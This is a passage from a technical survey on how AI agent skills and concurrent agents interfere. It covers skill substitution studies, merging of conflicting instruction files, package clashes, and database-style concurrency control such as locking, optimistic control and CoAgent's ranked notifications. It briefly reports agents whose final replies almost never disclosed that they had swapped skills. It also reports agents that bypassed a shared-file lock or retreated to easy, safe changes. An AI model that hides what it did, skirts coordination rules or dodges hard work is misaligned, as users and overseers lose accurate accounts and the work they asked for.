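The study ran 312 of the confirmed pairs on Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 5. Before any run, it extracted the requirements in each installed skill that a competent model would probably not meet without the skill, such as a ban on using git. A run's fidelity is the share of the top three applicable requirements that it meets.

Adding a similar skill reduced the share of runs that used the installed skill by 19.9 percentage points, compared with 5.9 points for an unrelated skill. Fidelity fell by 2.6 points, and by 5.6 points on the requirements that only the installed skill contains. The table breaks down the 2.6-point drop by which skills the model used. Its last two averages are calculated from the other columns.

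| Skills used in the run | Share of runs | Share of the lost fidelity | Average loss per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the similar skill (substitution) | 12.1% | 36% | 8.0 points |
| Neither skill | 38.0% | 45% | About 3 points |
| The installed skill, with or without the similar one | 49.9% | 20% | About 1 point |

About four fifths of the loss therefore came from runs that never used the installed skill. Interference in Yan and colleagues' narrow sense, the last row, accounts for about half a point of the 2.6. (The middle row isn't all conflict, because 30.3% of runs used no skill even when only the installed one was available.)

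This is weak evidence that two loaded skills are harmless to each other, because the last row includes runs in which the model never opened the similar skill, so its instructions could not interfere. *One Skill Takes Over* (Razmara, Azizi and Aryashad, 2026) reanalyzes the public run summaries, using only runs that used both skills. These runs met the requirements specific to the installed skill about 8 points less often than the matching runs with that skill alone. The models chose when to open both files, so the difference could reflect harder tasks as well as interference.

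None of this showed in task completion, because competing skills do the same job and either can finish it. Runs with only the installed skill completed 57.2% of tasks and met 57.3% of that skill's main requirements. Runs with only the similar skill completed 58.1% of tasks but met only 46.3% of the installed skill's main requirements. Completion did not fall when both were installed. The user would seldom have learned of the switch from the agent either, because its final reply named the skill it had used in only one of the 113 runs with a substitution.

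In 97% of the runs that opened the similar skill first, the agent did so before changing any file. Yan and colleagues therefore wrote a hook, a small program that the host runs before each tool call. It blocked the first attempt to read the similar skill and directed the model to the installed one. The model then used the installed skill in 96% of 179 such cases. Across all runs in this test, fidelity on the requirements found only in the installed skill rose by 9.1 points, and completion did not fall. Someone has to decide which skill has priority, and the agent loses anything that only the other skill would have contributed.

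### Both instruction files in the context

To study interference without the question of which file the model opens, Razmara and colleagues put both files in the context from the start. They wrote 16 pairs of skills, each with six rules and a worked example, and had a program check every rule. In one pair, both skills write commit messages:

- The rules on the subject line contradict each other, because one skill wants it to start with a label such as "feat:" and the other with a ticket number.
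- Both skills ask for a line that says whether the change was tested.
- Two rules about the ending are compatible if the writer arranges the last lines carefully.
- Three rules in each skill, such as a line giving the reason for the change, have nothing to do with the other skill.

Seven models followed 93% to 99% of a skill's rules when it was the only one loaded, and 61% to 62% when another skill for the same job was also loaded. Adding an unrelated skill made no difference. In 45% to 78% of outputs, the model followed all three independent rules of one skill and none of the other's. This nearly accounts for the 61% to 62% average, since following all six rules of one skill and only the shared rule of the other gives 7 out of 12, or 58%.

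The worked examples caused most of the interference. Each shows a finished output that follows only one skill, and the models tended to copy its format. Removing the examples reduced the all-or-nothing pattern to between 7% and 41% of outputs on the six models tested. Instead ending both files with the same example that followed both skills reduced it to between 1% and 15%.

With a single merged file written by Claude Opus 5.5, all seven models followed between 96% and 99% of the rules that one output could satisfy. Instructions about the conflict helped less. When told which skill had priority, the models followed 62% to 71% of those rules, compared with 60% for following one skill alone. The two strongest models reached 88% to 89% when told to apply both skills, but only about one output in five was fully correct.

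The loss is much larger than in Claude Code, probably because the researchers designed each pair to disagree and gave the model both files every time. Five of the seven models are small, and none is among today's strongest. Opus 5, which often read both skills in Yan and colleagues' runs, showed no loss when it opened the similar skill first.

### Sorting conflicts before merging

A merged file is only as good as the decisions behind it. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SkillFusion*, built a compiler that makes those decisions explicit. A language model first splits each skill into single rules and records each rule's type (such as format or tool use) and scope, meaning when it applies. It then sorts pairs of rules from different skills and treats each kind of conflict differently:

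| Kind | Example | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | Two rules demand incompatible actions at the same point | Apply each in its own situation, or state which has priority |
| Soft | Concise code and extensive comments | Write one rule that respects both, and check it against each original |
| Redundant | The same requirement in different words | Keep the more specific version |

Some contradictions between skills disappear once it is clear when each rule applies. For example, one spreadsheet skill requires the Python library openpyxl, and another allows only Python's standard library. These rules don't conflict if the first covers editing and the second covers audits of a workbook's structure.

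The researchers merged five public skills for each of three benchmarks, covering spreadsheets, web tasks and software repairs. Success was 4.8, 4.0 and 3.8 points higher, respectively, than with a merge that a model had written, criticised and revised. On spreadsheets, pasting the five files together did worse than using no skill. The merged skill beat the best single skill for each task, chosen in hindsight, on spreadsheets and web tasks but not on software repairs. The reported uncertainty covers only repeated runs of one merged file per benchmark, so a second merge of the same skills might do better or worse.

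Merging helped more in a coding test with synthetic skills, some of them written to conflict with each other. As the number of rules across four skills rose from 20 to 140, the success rate fell from 70.6% to 27.9% with unmerged skills and from 82.5% to 70.8% with the merged version. In a related test, even redundant rules lowered the success rate from 82.3% to 75.8%.

Real skills contradicted each other much less. The three public pools contain 16,483 possible pairs of rules from different skills, and the compiler labelled 7 as hard conflicts, 239 as soft and 37 as redundant. These counts may be low because the compiler examined only the 2,580 pairs that passed a filter. In a separate audit of 300 pairs, it missed 10 of the 60 that people had judged incompatible and wrongly flagged 9 of the other 240. Removing the filter cut the misses to 5 but raised the false alarms to 24. The merged skills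 then performed worse, perhaps because the compiler had changed rules unnecessarily.

### Package versions and module names

SkillFusion deliberately drops requirements such as "Python 3.11 must be installed" from the merged instructions, so merging does not resolve clashes between the software that two skills need. Kassis and colleagues found many such clashes in their own skill library. Ten of their skills need an older version of Python than the project uses, and some pairs need incompatible versions of packages such as NumPy, which handles numerical computing.

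Suppose skill A needs an older NumPy and skill B a newer one, and the agent installs B's version halfway through A's work. A's next script may stop with an error or, worse, give different numbers. The skills interfere even though neither has touched the other's files, because installing a package writes to a directory that both skills' scripts read.

File names can also clash. Forty of the 163 skills include a helper file called _common.py. Python loads a module of a given name once per process and then reuses it, so a process that imports the helpers of two skills gets the first skill's file both times. The maintainers worried that a test would silently check the wrong file.

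To avoid these clashes, the maintainers test each skill in its own process, with a temporary environment that contains only the packages it needs. An agent that runs every script as a separate command will usually avoid the name clash, but it still needs separate environments to avoid the version clash. The test system creates these environments for the maintainers' runs, but a user's agent isn't protected unless something creates them for it too. The environments also take time to build, which is partly why only 20 of the library's 105 test suites run automatically on proposed changes. With separate environments, skills still share the model's context.

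### Can prose have a footprint or a rely condition?

Bernstein's conditions are useless for two loaded skills because every pair fails them, including the unrelated pairs that did no harm in the experiments. Any word in the context can affect the model's next action, so each skill's read set includes the other's instructions, and loading a skill writes to the other's read set.

The package format lets authors declare some of what a skill does outside the context through an optional field, allowed-tools, which lists the tools the skill expects to use. Of the 163 scientific skills, 100 include this field, but 94 of those list a shell, which doesn't show which objects the skill will read or change. Hosts may also ignore the field.

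A rely condition is easier to write, and the scoped rules that Huang and colleagues extract are already close to one. For example, someone writing a commit-message skill could state that no other loaded text contradicts its rules on commit messages. A checker could then compare that condition with the rules of each other loaded skill, much as Jones's method compares guarantee and rely conditions.

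It is hard to show that a skill works whenever the condition holds, because the skill's text doesn't determine what the model does. In tests by Razmara and colleagues, models dropped rules that nothing in the other skill's file contradicted. Even without worked examples or interacting rules, four of the six models followed both skills in full 24 to 33 percentage points less often than expected from their results on single skills. It is therefore not enough to require that no contradictory rule is loaded.

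Certifying each skill separately doesn't ensure that they will work together. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) tested skills that each consist of 20 learned vectors placed before a small model's input. One skill moves the first digit of a string to the end, turning 26647378 into 66473782. Another swaps each pair of neighbouring digits, turning that result into 66747328. When both skills were used in one model call, average accuracy was at most 7.6% on each of the seven combinations of model and task. When they were used in two calls, with the first result passed to the second, average accuracy was between 88.2% and 100%.

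On one model, training a skill beside a particular partner raised median accuracy to 98.0% when both ran in one call. With a different partner block that had learned the same operation and scored at least 90% alone, the median fell to 12.7%. Written instructions may be less fragile. On the largest model tested, which is still small, pairs of written skills that edited different fields of a record came, in 16 of 18 cases, within 10 points of their accuracy when run in two separate calls.

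The experiments support a stronger rely condition, that the context contains no other instructions for the same job. A host can enforce it with a hook like Yan and colleagues', or by giving each skill its own model call and passing on only the result. But separate calls can't produce a single commit message that follows two sets of rules unless a later step combines their results, and the original problem recurs in that step.

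### What a check before installation can catch

Some clashes can be detected before anything runs, and the simplest is a duplicate skill. In Claude Code, a skill in the user's personal directory hides a project skill of the same name, which reduced use of the project skill by 35 points in Yan and colleagues' tests. *Skilldex* (2026), a package manager for skills, warns the user if a skill is already installed at another level, such as personal or project, but installs it anyway.

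Two differently named skills for the same job are harder to find. Yan and colleagues found that similar descriptions were a poor guide, because in most similarity bands only 10% to 37% of the pairs from different projects did the same job. A security scanner that Kassis and colleagues use flagged 301 pairs in their library as having complementary descriptions, but none of the 20 pairs with the most similar wording was among them. A model that reads both files in full does better and can also look for contradictory rules. Comparing requirement lists and file names is enough to find version and module clashes, provided the lists are complete.

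A check run before a request arrives can't fully determine which skills the model will open, because that depends partly on the request. When both skill files are in the context, their load order also matters. In Razmara and colleagues' tests, when one skill displaced the other, GPT-4.1 followed the first-listed skill 77% of the time and Phi-4-mini, a small open model, 3%, so a result for one model may not hold for another. Repeating the same run also changed whether the agent used the installed skill in about one in nine comparisons.

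Skills also change after installation. The scientific library has published nearly ten releases a month, and a new sentence in one skill's description can redirect requests that used to reach another. A host would have to repeat the check after every update to the model or to either skill in a pair, and could still miss conflicts that appear only when a third skill is present. For example, if one skill limits a message to five lines and two others each require three separate lines, a message can satisfy any two of the skills but not all three.

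## Detecting and repairing conflicts while skills run

A check before installation cannot catch every conflict, so a system that runs skills at the same time also has to handle conflicts as they arise. Database software has done this since the 1970s. It lets many programs overlap, tracks what each one reads and writes, and intervenes when the overlap could produce a result that running the programs one at a time could not.

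### What serializability preserves

A concurrent run is serializable if its outcome equals that of running the same skills one after another in some order. For agents, *CoAgent* requires that every object end in the state that the serial order would have left, and that every read return what the agent would have seen at its place in that order. The requirement on reads protects people who act on a skill's report. Suppose one skill moves 50 from a savings account to a current account while another adds up the two balances. If the second skill reads both balances between the withdrawal and the deposit, both accounts end up right, but the reported total is 50 too low.

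Serializability lets us reuse certificates that people have checked one skill at a time. In a serial run, each skill starts in the state that the previous one left, and nothing else acts during its turn. If each skill's precondition holds when its turn comes, every certificate applies. A serializable run has the same outcome as a serial one, so the certificates carry over to it. Invariants carry over too, even if nobody has written them down. If each skill, run alone, never leaves an account overdrawn, no serializable run of those skills leaves it overdrawn.

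Each skill's postcondition is true when its turn in the serial order ends, but a later skill may undo it. The parallel rule of rely-guarantee reasoning is stronger because it guarantees that both postconditions are true when both skills have finished.

The argument also holds only if every skill's precondition is true when it runs, and sometimes no order allows that. Suppose skill A converts customers.csv to a spreadsheet and then deletes the original, while skill B loads customers.csv into a database and then deletes the original. Whichever skill runs second finds no file, so one of the two fails in every serializable run. If both read the file before either deletes it, the user gets the spreadsheet and the database. That run matches no serial order, so software that enforces serializability would prevent it. The skills are at fault because they delete a file that someone else may need.

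More often only one order works, as when one skill publishes a draft and another deletes old drafts, so someone has to choose the order.

A test from database theory represents a run as a graph with one node per skill. An arrow goes from A to B if a step of A came before a conflicting step of B. The run is conflict-serializable exactly when the graph has no cycle. In the canary run, arrows pointed both ways between the two agents, so the run was not conflict-serializable.

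### Two-phase locking

The oldest way to prevent such circles is two-phase locking, which has four rules:

1. Before a skill reads an object, it takes a shared lock on it. Several skills may hold shared locks on the same object.
2. Before a skill writes an object, it takes an exclusive lock on it, which it can get only when no other skill holds a lock there.
3. A skill that cannot get a lock waits.
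4. Once a skill has released any lock, it takes no more. In the usual version, it keeps every lock until it finishes.

The fourth rule prevents circles in the graph. Each skill has a moment when it first holds all the locks it will ever need. If A and B conflict over an object and A locks it first, B can lock it only after A releases it, and A releases it only after A's moment has passed. A's moment therefore comes before B's. Every arrow in the graph points from an earlier moment to a later one, so the arrows cannot form a circle.

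In the example of two purchases from one account, both skills take a shared lock and read a balance of 100. Each then requests an exclusive lock and waits for the other to release its shared lock. The software breaks this deadlock by undoing one skill's work and restarting that skill after the other has paid. The restarted skill reads a balance of 30 and declines the purchase.

### Optimistic control

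Optimistic control, which H. T. Kung and John Robinson published in 1981, lets skills run without locks and looks for conflicts at the end:

1. While a skill runs, the software records the version of everything it reads and keeps its writes in a private buffer.
2. When the skill finishes, the software checks whether another skill has since changed anything it read.
3. If nothing has changed, the software installs all the buffered writes in one indivisible step. Otherwise it discards them and the skill starts again.

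The serial order is the order in which skills pass the check. In the purchase example, skills A and B both read 100 and prepare a payment. A passes the check and pays. B fails it, starts again, reads 30 and declines.

### Why agents fit both methods badly

Both methods assume short programs. To see how much this matters for optimistic control, suppose other skills change each object independently, once every 1,000 minutes on average, and a program reads all its objects at the start.

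| Program | Objects read | Running time | Chance of failing the check | Average number of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database transaction | 50 | 5 milliseconds | About 4 in a million | 1 |
| Agent | 50 | 10 minutes | 39% | 1.6 |
| Slower agent that reads more | 100 | 20 minutes | 86% | 7.4 |

Each failed attempt discards minutes of a model's reasoning. Under locking, an agent that reads 50 objects would instead stop everyone else from changing them for ten minutes. Agents do read this widely. When two of them begin with a broad search, each holds shared locks on objects the other will want to change, so deadlock becomes common.

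Optimistic control has to buffer writes, but an agent repairing a live server has to apply a change to see whether it worked. Locking allows immediate writes, but to break a deadlock the software must abort one of the skills and undo its writes, and a running cluster has no general undo command.

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor with built-in agents, reported in early 2026 that when twenty of its agents coordinated through one shared file with a lock, they slowed to the throughput of two or three and spent most of their time waiting. Some agents failed while holding the lock, and others changed the file without taking it. In a follow-up, Cursor added that agents forgot to release locks and that more prompting didn't help. Cursor then tried optimistic concurrency control, which rejects a write if the state has changed since the agent last read it. This was more robust, but the agents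 began to avoid hard tasks and make small, safe changes, and the company eventually separated them into planners and workers.

These are a company's recollections of its own engineering, without a controlled comparison. Some of the trouble came from relying on the agents to manage the locks themselves. Software that takes and releases locks automatically would prevent forgotten releases, but agents would still have to wait for locks.

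Yang and colleagues note that protecting smaller units of work, such as one tool call at a time, shortens the period in which conflicts can occur. But it also guarantees less. If reading an account's balance is one protected unit and paying from it is another, the account can still be overdrawn even though both units are isolated.

Another option is a weaker guarantee such as snapshot isolation. Each agent reads from a fixed copy of the state and conflicts only with agents that write the same objects, so readers and writers never wait for each other. But two agents can each change something the other has read without conflicting, as in the earlier example where two programs start from the same two true facts and leave both false.

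### Undoing actions that have already taken effect

If writes can't wait in a buffer, the software needs a way to reverse them. In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed one for long database jobs they called sagas. Each step of a saga has a compensating action, such as cancelling a booking, that runs if a later step fails.

Compensating for a skill's action may not undo all its effects. If a skill halves a price and restores it an hour later, the shop still has to honour the orders placed in between. The order of reversal also matters. Suppose a stock count is 80, skill B adds 10 and skill C adds 5, making 95. Reversing B by restoring the count to 80 would erase C's addition. The software has to undo C's addition, then B's, and then repeat C's, which gives 85.

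It may also be too late to work out how to undo an action after it has run. For example, once a database is deleted, nothing remains to show what it contained. CoAgent therefore requires every tool that changes something to have three parts. The first runs just before the action and saves whatever a reversal would need, such as a copy of the database. The second performs the action. The third is a script that can restore the earlier state at any time until the agent's work is final.

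### A serial order fixed at launch

CoAgent is software that sits between agents and the tools they call. It combines compensation with the agents' ability to revise their plans. When one agent changes something another has read, CoAgent notifies the second agent instead of blocking or restarting it. The second agent decides whether the change matters and corrects only the affected work.

Telling agents when their inputs change is not always enough to resolve a conflict. Suppose x and y are both 8, agent A has to set x to half of y, and agent B has to set y to half of x. Both read 8 and write 4. Each is then told that its input has changed, so both write 2, then 1, and keep halving forever, although either agent could have finished immediately if it had run first.

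The software avoids this by giving each agent a rank at launch. The result must match what the agents would produce running one at a time in rank order, and messages go only from lower ranks to higher ones. If A has the lower rank, only B receives a message about a change. B corrects y to 2 and the run ends with x = 4 and y = 2, as if A had run first. Four mechanisms maintain the order.

**Filtered reads.** An agent sees its own writes and those of lower-ranked agents, but not those of higher-ranked agents, even if they have already happened. For files, the software keeps a copy after every write and serves the right one. Where it can't copy the state, such as a list of running programs, it records the query's result after every write. For anything else, it temporarily reverses the higher-ranked writes and runs the call on the live system.

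Writes take effect immediately, so they may arrive out of rank order. Suppose a record holds 80, B (rank 2) adds 10, and A (rank 1) then sets the record to 100. In rank order the result would be 110, so the software reverses B's addition, applies A's write and adds B's 10 again. If B had instead set the record to 30, its write would have overwritten A's in rank order, so the software would leave 30 in place and only note A's write in the record's history.

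**Notifications.** When a lower-ranked agent writes something that a higher-ranked agent has read, the higher-ranked agent receives the new value before its next step. It may keep its work, change part of it or withdraw it. If the higher-ranked agent has already finished, the software reopens it.

**Held actions.** The software refuses an irreversible action, such as sending an email or making a payment, until every lower-ranked agent has finalized its work, then notifies the waiting agent that it can proceed. Agents that mostly send emails or make payments therefore gain little from running at the same time.

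In the two purchases, suppose A has the lower rank. Both read a balance of 100, and A pays. The software holds B's payment until A's work is final and notifies B that the balance is now 30. B should then decline to pay. If B misses what the message means, the protocol does not stop the payment, and the account ends at −40. The bank's indivisible operation would refuse the payment regardless, because it pays only if the balance covers the price.

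#### Three assumptions about agents

The guarantee assumes that:

- an agent running alone, from a state that meets its needs, finishes and does its job;
- every action goes through a registered tool and stays within the tool's declared footprint, and an agent takes in each notification before it acts again;
- an agent that receives a notification correctly judges whether the change undermines its plan, and redoes exactly the work that depended on the old value.

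The first assumption resembles an "always" certificate with a promise of progress added, which is more than most agents can offer. It also requires the serial order to give each agent a starting state it can work from, so the guarantee doesn't cover the two skills that delete customers.csv. The middleware can enforce much of the second assumption by refusing calls to anything else, but whoever built the tools still has to supply the footprints.

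The paper's proof sketch compares the real run with an imaginary one in which every action happens at its agent's rank. The writes match because the software reverses and reorders those in the real run. The reads match because each notified agent behaves as if it had read the right value originally. In the imaginary run, every arrow in the graph points from a lower rank to a higher one, so the graph has no cycles.

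The step about reads depends entirely on the agents' judgement. The software can deliver a notification, but it can't detect when an agent wrongly dismisses it, so a faulty run looks like a correct one when it ends. The Airlock of Ciliberto and colleagues instead refuses a call unless a small program has checked the proof.

The guarantee also applies only once every agent has finished and no message is waiting. Until then, the shared state may be wrong, and people or programs outside the system can see it and act on it. Under the three assumptions, the run does end. The lowest-ranked agent never receives a notification, so it finishes. The next one then stops receiving them and finishes too, and so on up the ranks.

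### Ten workloads designed to conflict

Lyu and colleagues tested the software on ten pairs of agents. One agent in each pair had a task from a benchmark of simulated office work or live cluster repair, and the researchers wrote the other agent's task to conflict with it. They ran each pair ten times under each arrangement, using a cheap model, DeepSeek v4 flash. A trial passed if its end state matched the result of running the two agents one after the other, in either order. The last column gives times for a single run of the canary case.

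| Arrangement | Trials that passed | Speed relative to serial | Token cost relative to serial | Canary case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent after the other | Reference | 1 | 1 | 50.2 seconds |
| Both at once, uncoordinated | 13% | About 1.5 | Close to 1 | 31.8 seconds, wrong result |
| Two-phase locking | Far more than uncoordinated | 1.04 | Substantially above 1 | 53.1 seconds |
| Optimistic control | Far more than uncoordinated | 0.93 | 1.83 | 63.7 seconds |
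| CoAgent | About 5% below the reference | 1.4 | 1.15 | 32.8 seconds |

Locking produced 0.81 deadlocks per trial, and optimistic control produced 0.95 restarts. Both therefore lost nearly all the time that concurrency could save, or more. Even uncoordinated agents were only about 1.5 times as fast as serial ones, because the slower task determines when both are done, so a speedup of 1.4 is most of what was possible.

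Under optimistic control, the agent creating the canary had to discard about 32 seconds of work because its opening search had read everything that the repair agent later changed. The notification protocol saved time because the same agent learned of the repaired image, replaced only that field in its new deployment and kept everything else. The correction was in place 6.4 seconds after the repair.

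The 13% shows that uncoordinated agents rarely escape a conflict by luck. It isn't an estimate of how often ordinary parallel agents go wrong, because the researchers chose tasks that conflict. Every test used two agents, so the results don't show how well the protocol would work with twenty, where one change by a low-ranked agent could trigger notifications to many others.

In five of the 100 trials, an agent received a notification and misjudged whether it mattered. With so few trials, the underlying rate could plausibly be between 2% and 11%. Lyu and colleagues expect stronger models to do better, which is reasonable but untested. Even a small rate can make mistakes likely in larger teams. If an agent had an independent 5% chance of misjudging each notification that mattered, a run with 20 of them would have a 64% chance of at least one mistake.

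In the separate test with 71 cluster-maintenance tasks, agents restricted to registered tools completed 63, while agents with an open command line completed 45. The restricted agents also took 80% as much time and cost 86% as much to run. Lyu and colleagues attribute the gain to the tools, which served as a checklist of faults seen earlier, so the gain doesn't reflect better handling of conflicts.

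### How much failure does concurrency explain?

Yang and colleagues argue that many failures attributed to poor communication between agents are concurrency failures. They support this with rates from two studies and propose a concurrency cause for each. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) classifies faults from the logs of popular multi-agent systems in a catalogue called MAST. *Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives each agent one part of a data set and has the team compute an answer that depends on all of it, such as the largest number or a sorted list.

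| Reported rate | Cause proposed by Yang and colleagues | What the original study recorded |
|---|---|---|
| 36.9%, misalignment between agents | Stale reads, inconsistent state | Behaviour such as not asking for clarification, drifting off task or acting against one's own reasoning |
| 37.2%, premature submission | Missing synchronisation | An agent answers before it has heard from enough of the others |
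| 29.9%, consensus failure | Conflicting states | Agents submit different answers |

None of the six kinds of behaviour in the MAST category is a stale read or a lost update. In the study's later version, which covers 1,642 logs, the category accounts for about 32% of faults. Its largest kind, at 13.2%, is an agent acting against its own reasoning, which can happen with no other agent present. *CoAgent* cites the same audit as including agents that act on one resource unaware of each other, but no category in the catalogue records that. Some of the systems pass work from one role to the next, which leaves less room for overlapping writes.

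The two *Silo-Bench* rates come from 301 classified runs, of which 153 succeeded. Yang and colleagues add the rates and describe the sum as 67.1% of failures. But the rates are shares of all 301 runs, and the sum counts 67 runs twice because they showed both faults. In total, 135 runs showed at least one of the faults. If none of those runs succeeded, they make up about nine in ten of the 148 failures, a higher share than the reported 67.1%.

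The proposed cause is harder to accept. Agents in *Silo-Bench* work in rounds, seeing what others sent or wrote only when the next round starts, and no agent changes another's data. In one run with 100 agents, an agent submitted its answer after contacting only 28 of them. A rule that blocks early answers would have helped, so synchronisation was missing in that sense, but no other agent had changed anything it relied on. In another run, 86 of 100 agents agreed on one number and the rest submitted eleven other numbers. Liu and colleagues, three of whom also co-wrote the position paper, say the main problem is combining the information once it has arrived. In 28.6% of the runs, an agent had received all the data it needed and still computed the wrong answer.

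*Silo-Bench* also compares each team with a single agent that sees all the data. On the hardest tasks, teams of 50 and 100 agents using one of the models never succeeded, but the single agent succeeded on only 26.7% and 10.0% of tasks at those sizes. This comparison includes every loss from splitting the work, such as those from messages that agents misread, so it can't isolate interference.

The share of real failures that concurrency causes is therefore unknown. It could be small, or large but hidden, because a log of one agent's conversation doesn't show that a file changed between two of the agent's steps. Yang and colleagues call for benchmarks that vary how much agents compete for the same objects, which would reveal more about this share than relabelling old logs. A team can also run the same tasks serially, then concurrently, and compare the failures, as Lyu and colleagues did with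 their ten pairs.

Better models may remove some of these failures, but probably not all. In the canary run, every read was accurate when the agent made it, but the repair agent's closing check listed the new deployment, so a more careful agent could have looked at its image. Lyu and colleagues therefore go a little too far in concluding that no stronger model would have acted differently. An agent that had already finished, however, would have had no chance to check the image.

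### A central check on every action

Some systems pass every action through one program that blocks any action that breaks its fixed rules, rather than trying to order the skills' actions. *AEROS* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes such a design for robots. Each robot has one agent, which calls skills from installable packages, and a runtime checks each call against rules on permissions, actuators, motion and resources. A speed limit then applies to every skill, whichever package it came from and whether or not its author knew about the limit.

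In a test with 1,800 requests, the checker blocked every invalid one and admitted every valid one. As Qin and colleagues point out, the rules guarantee this result, so the test shows only that they implemented the rules correctly. In simulation, the robot completed all three kinds of task in every trial, with or without the checker. The checker therefore does not help the robot finish tasks, though it does block forbidden actions.

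Serializability preserves every invariant that each skill preserves when it runs alone, including unwritten ones, but it doesn't help if one skill breaks an invariant by itself. A central check stops that skill, but only if someone has turned the invariant into a rule.

Checking actions one at a time can also fail to enforce a written rule. Suppose a shelf holds 10 kilograms and two arms each ask to place a 6-kilogram box. If the checker approves both requests while the shelf is empty, the shelf will be overloaded. The checker has to reserve capacity for the first box as soon as it approves the request. Blocking an action must also be safe. If a robot needs a metre to stop, refusing its next forward command half a metre from a wall won't prevent a collision, so shields work out in advance which states still leave a safe action. The robot in *AEROS* selects its skills in a single sequential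 loop, and none of the paper's eight experiments tests overlapping skills.

Even a perfect check doesn't guarantee that each skill reaches its result, because a certificate assumes that the skill's own actions take effect, and a blocked action doesn't. Qin and colleagues have the agent replan after every step, which in simulation raised success from 51–72% to 100% when some steps failed at random. A random failure may disappear on the next attempt, but a rule keeps blocking the same action for as long as the state stays the same. If the shelf is full, the agent can use all ten of its allowed new plans and still be holding the box, unless one of them involves a different shelf.
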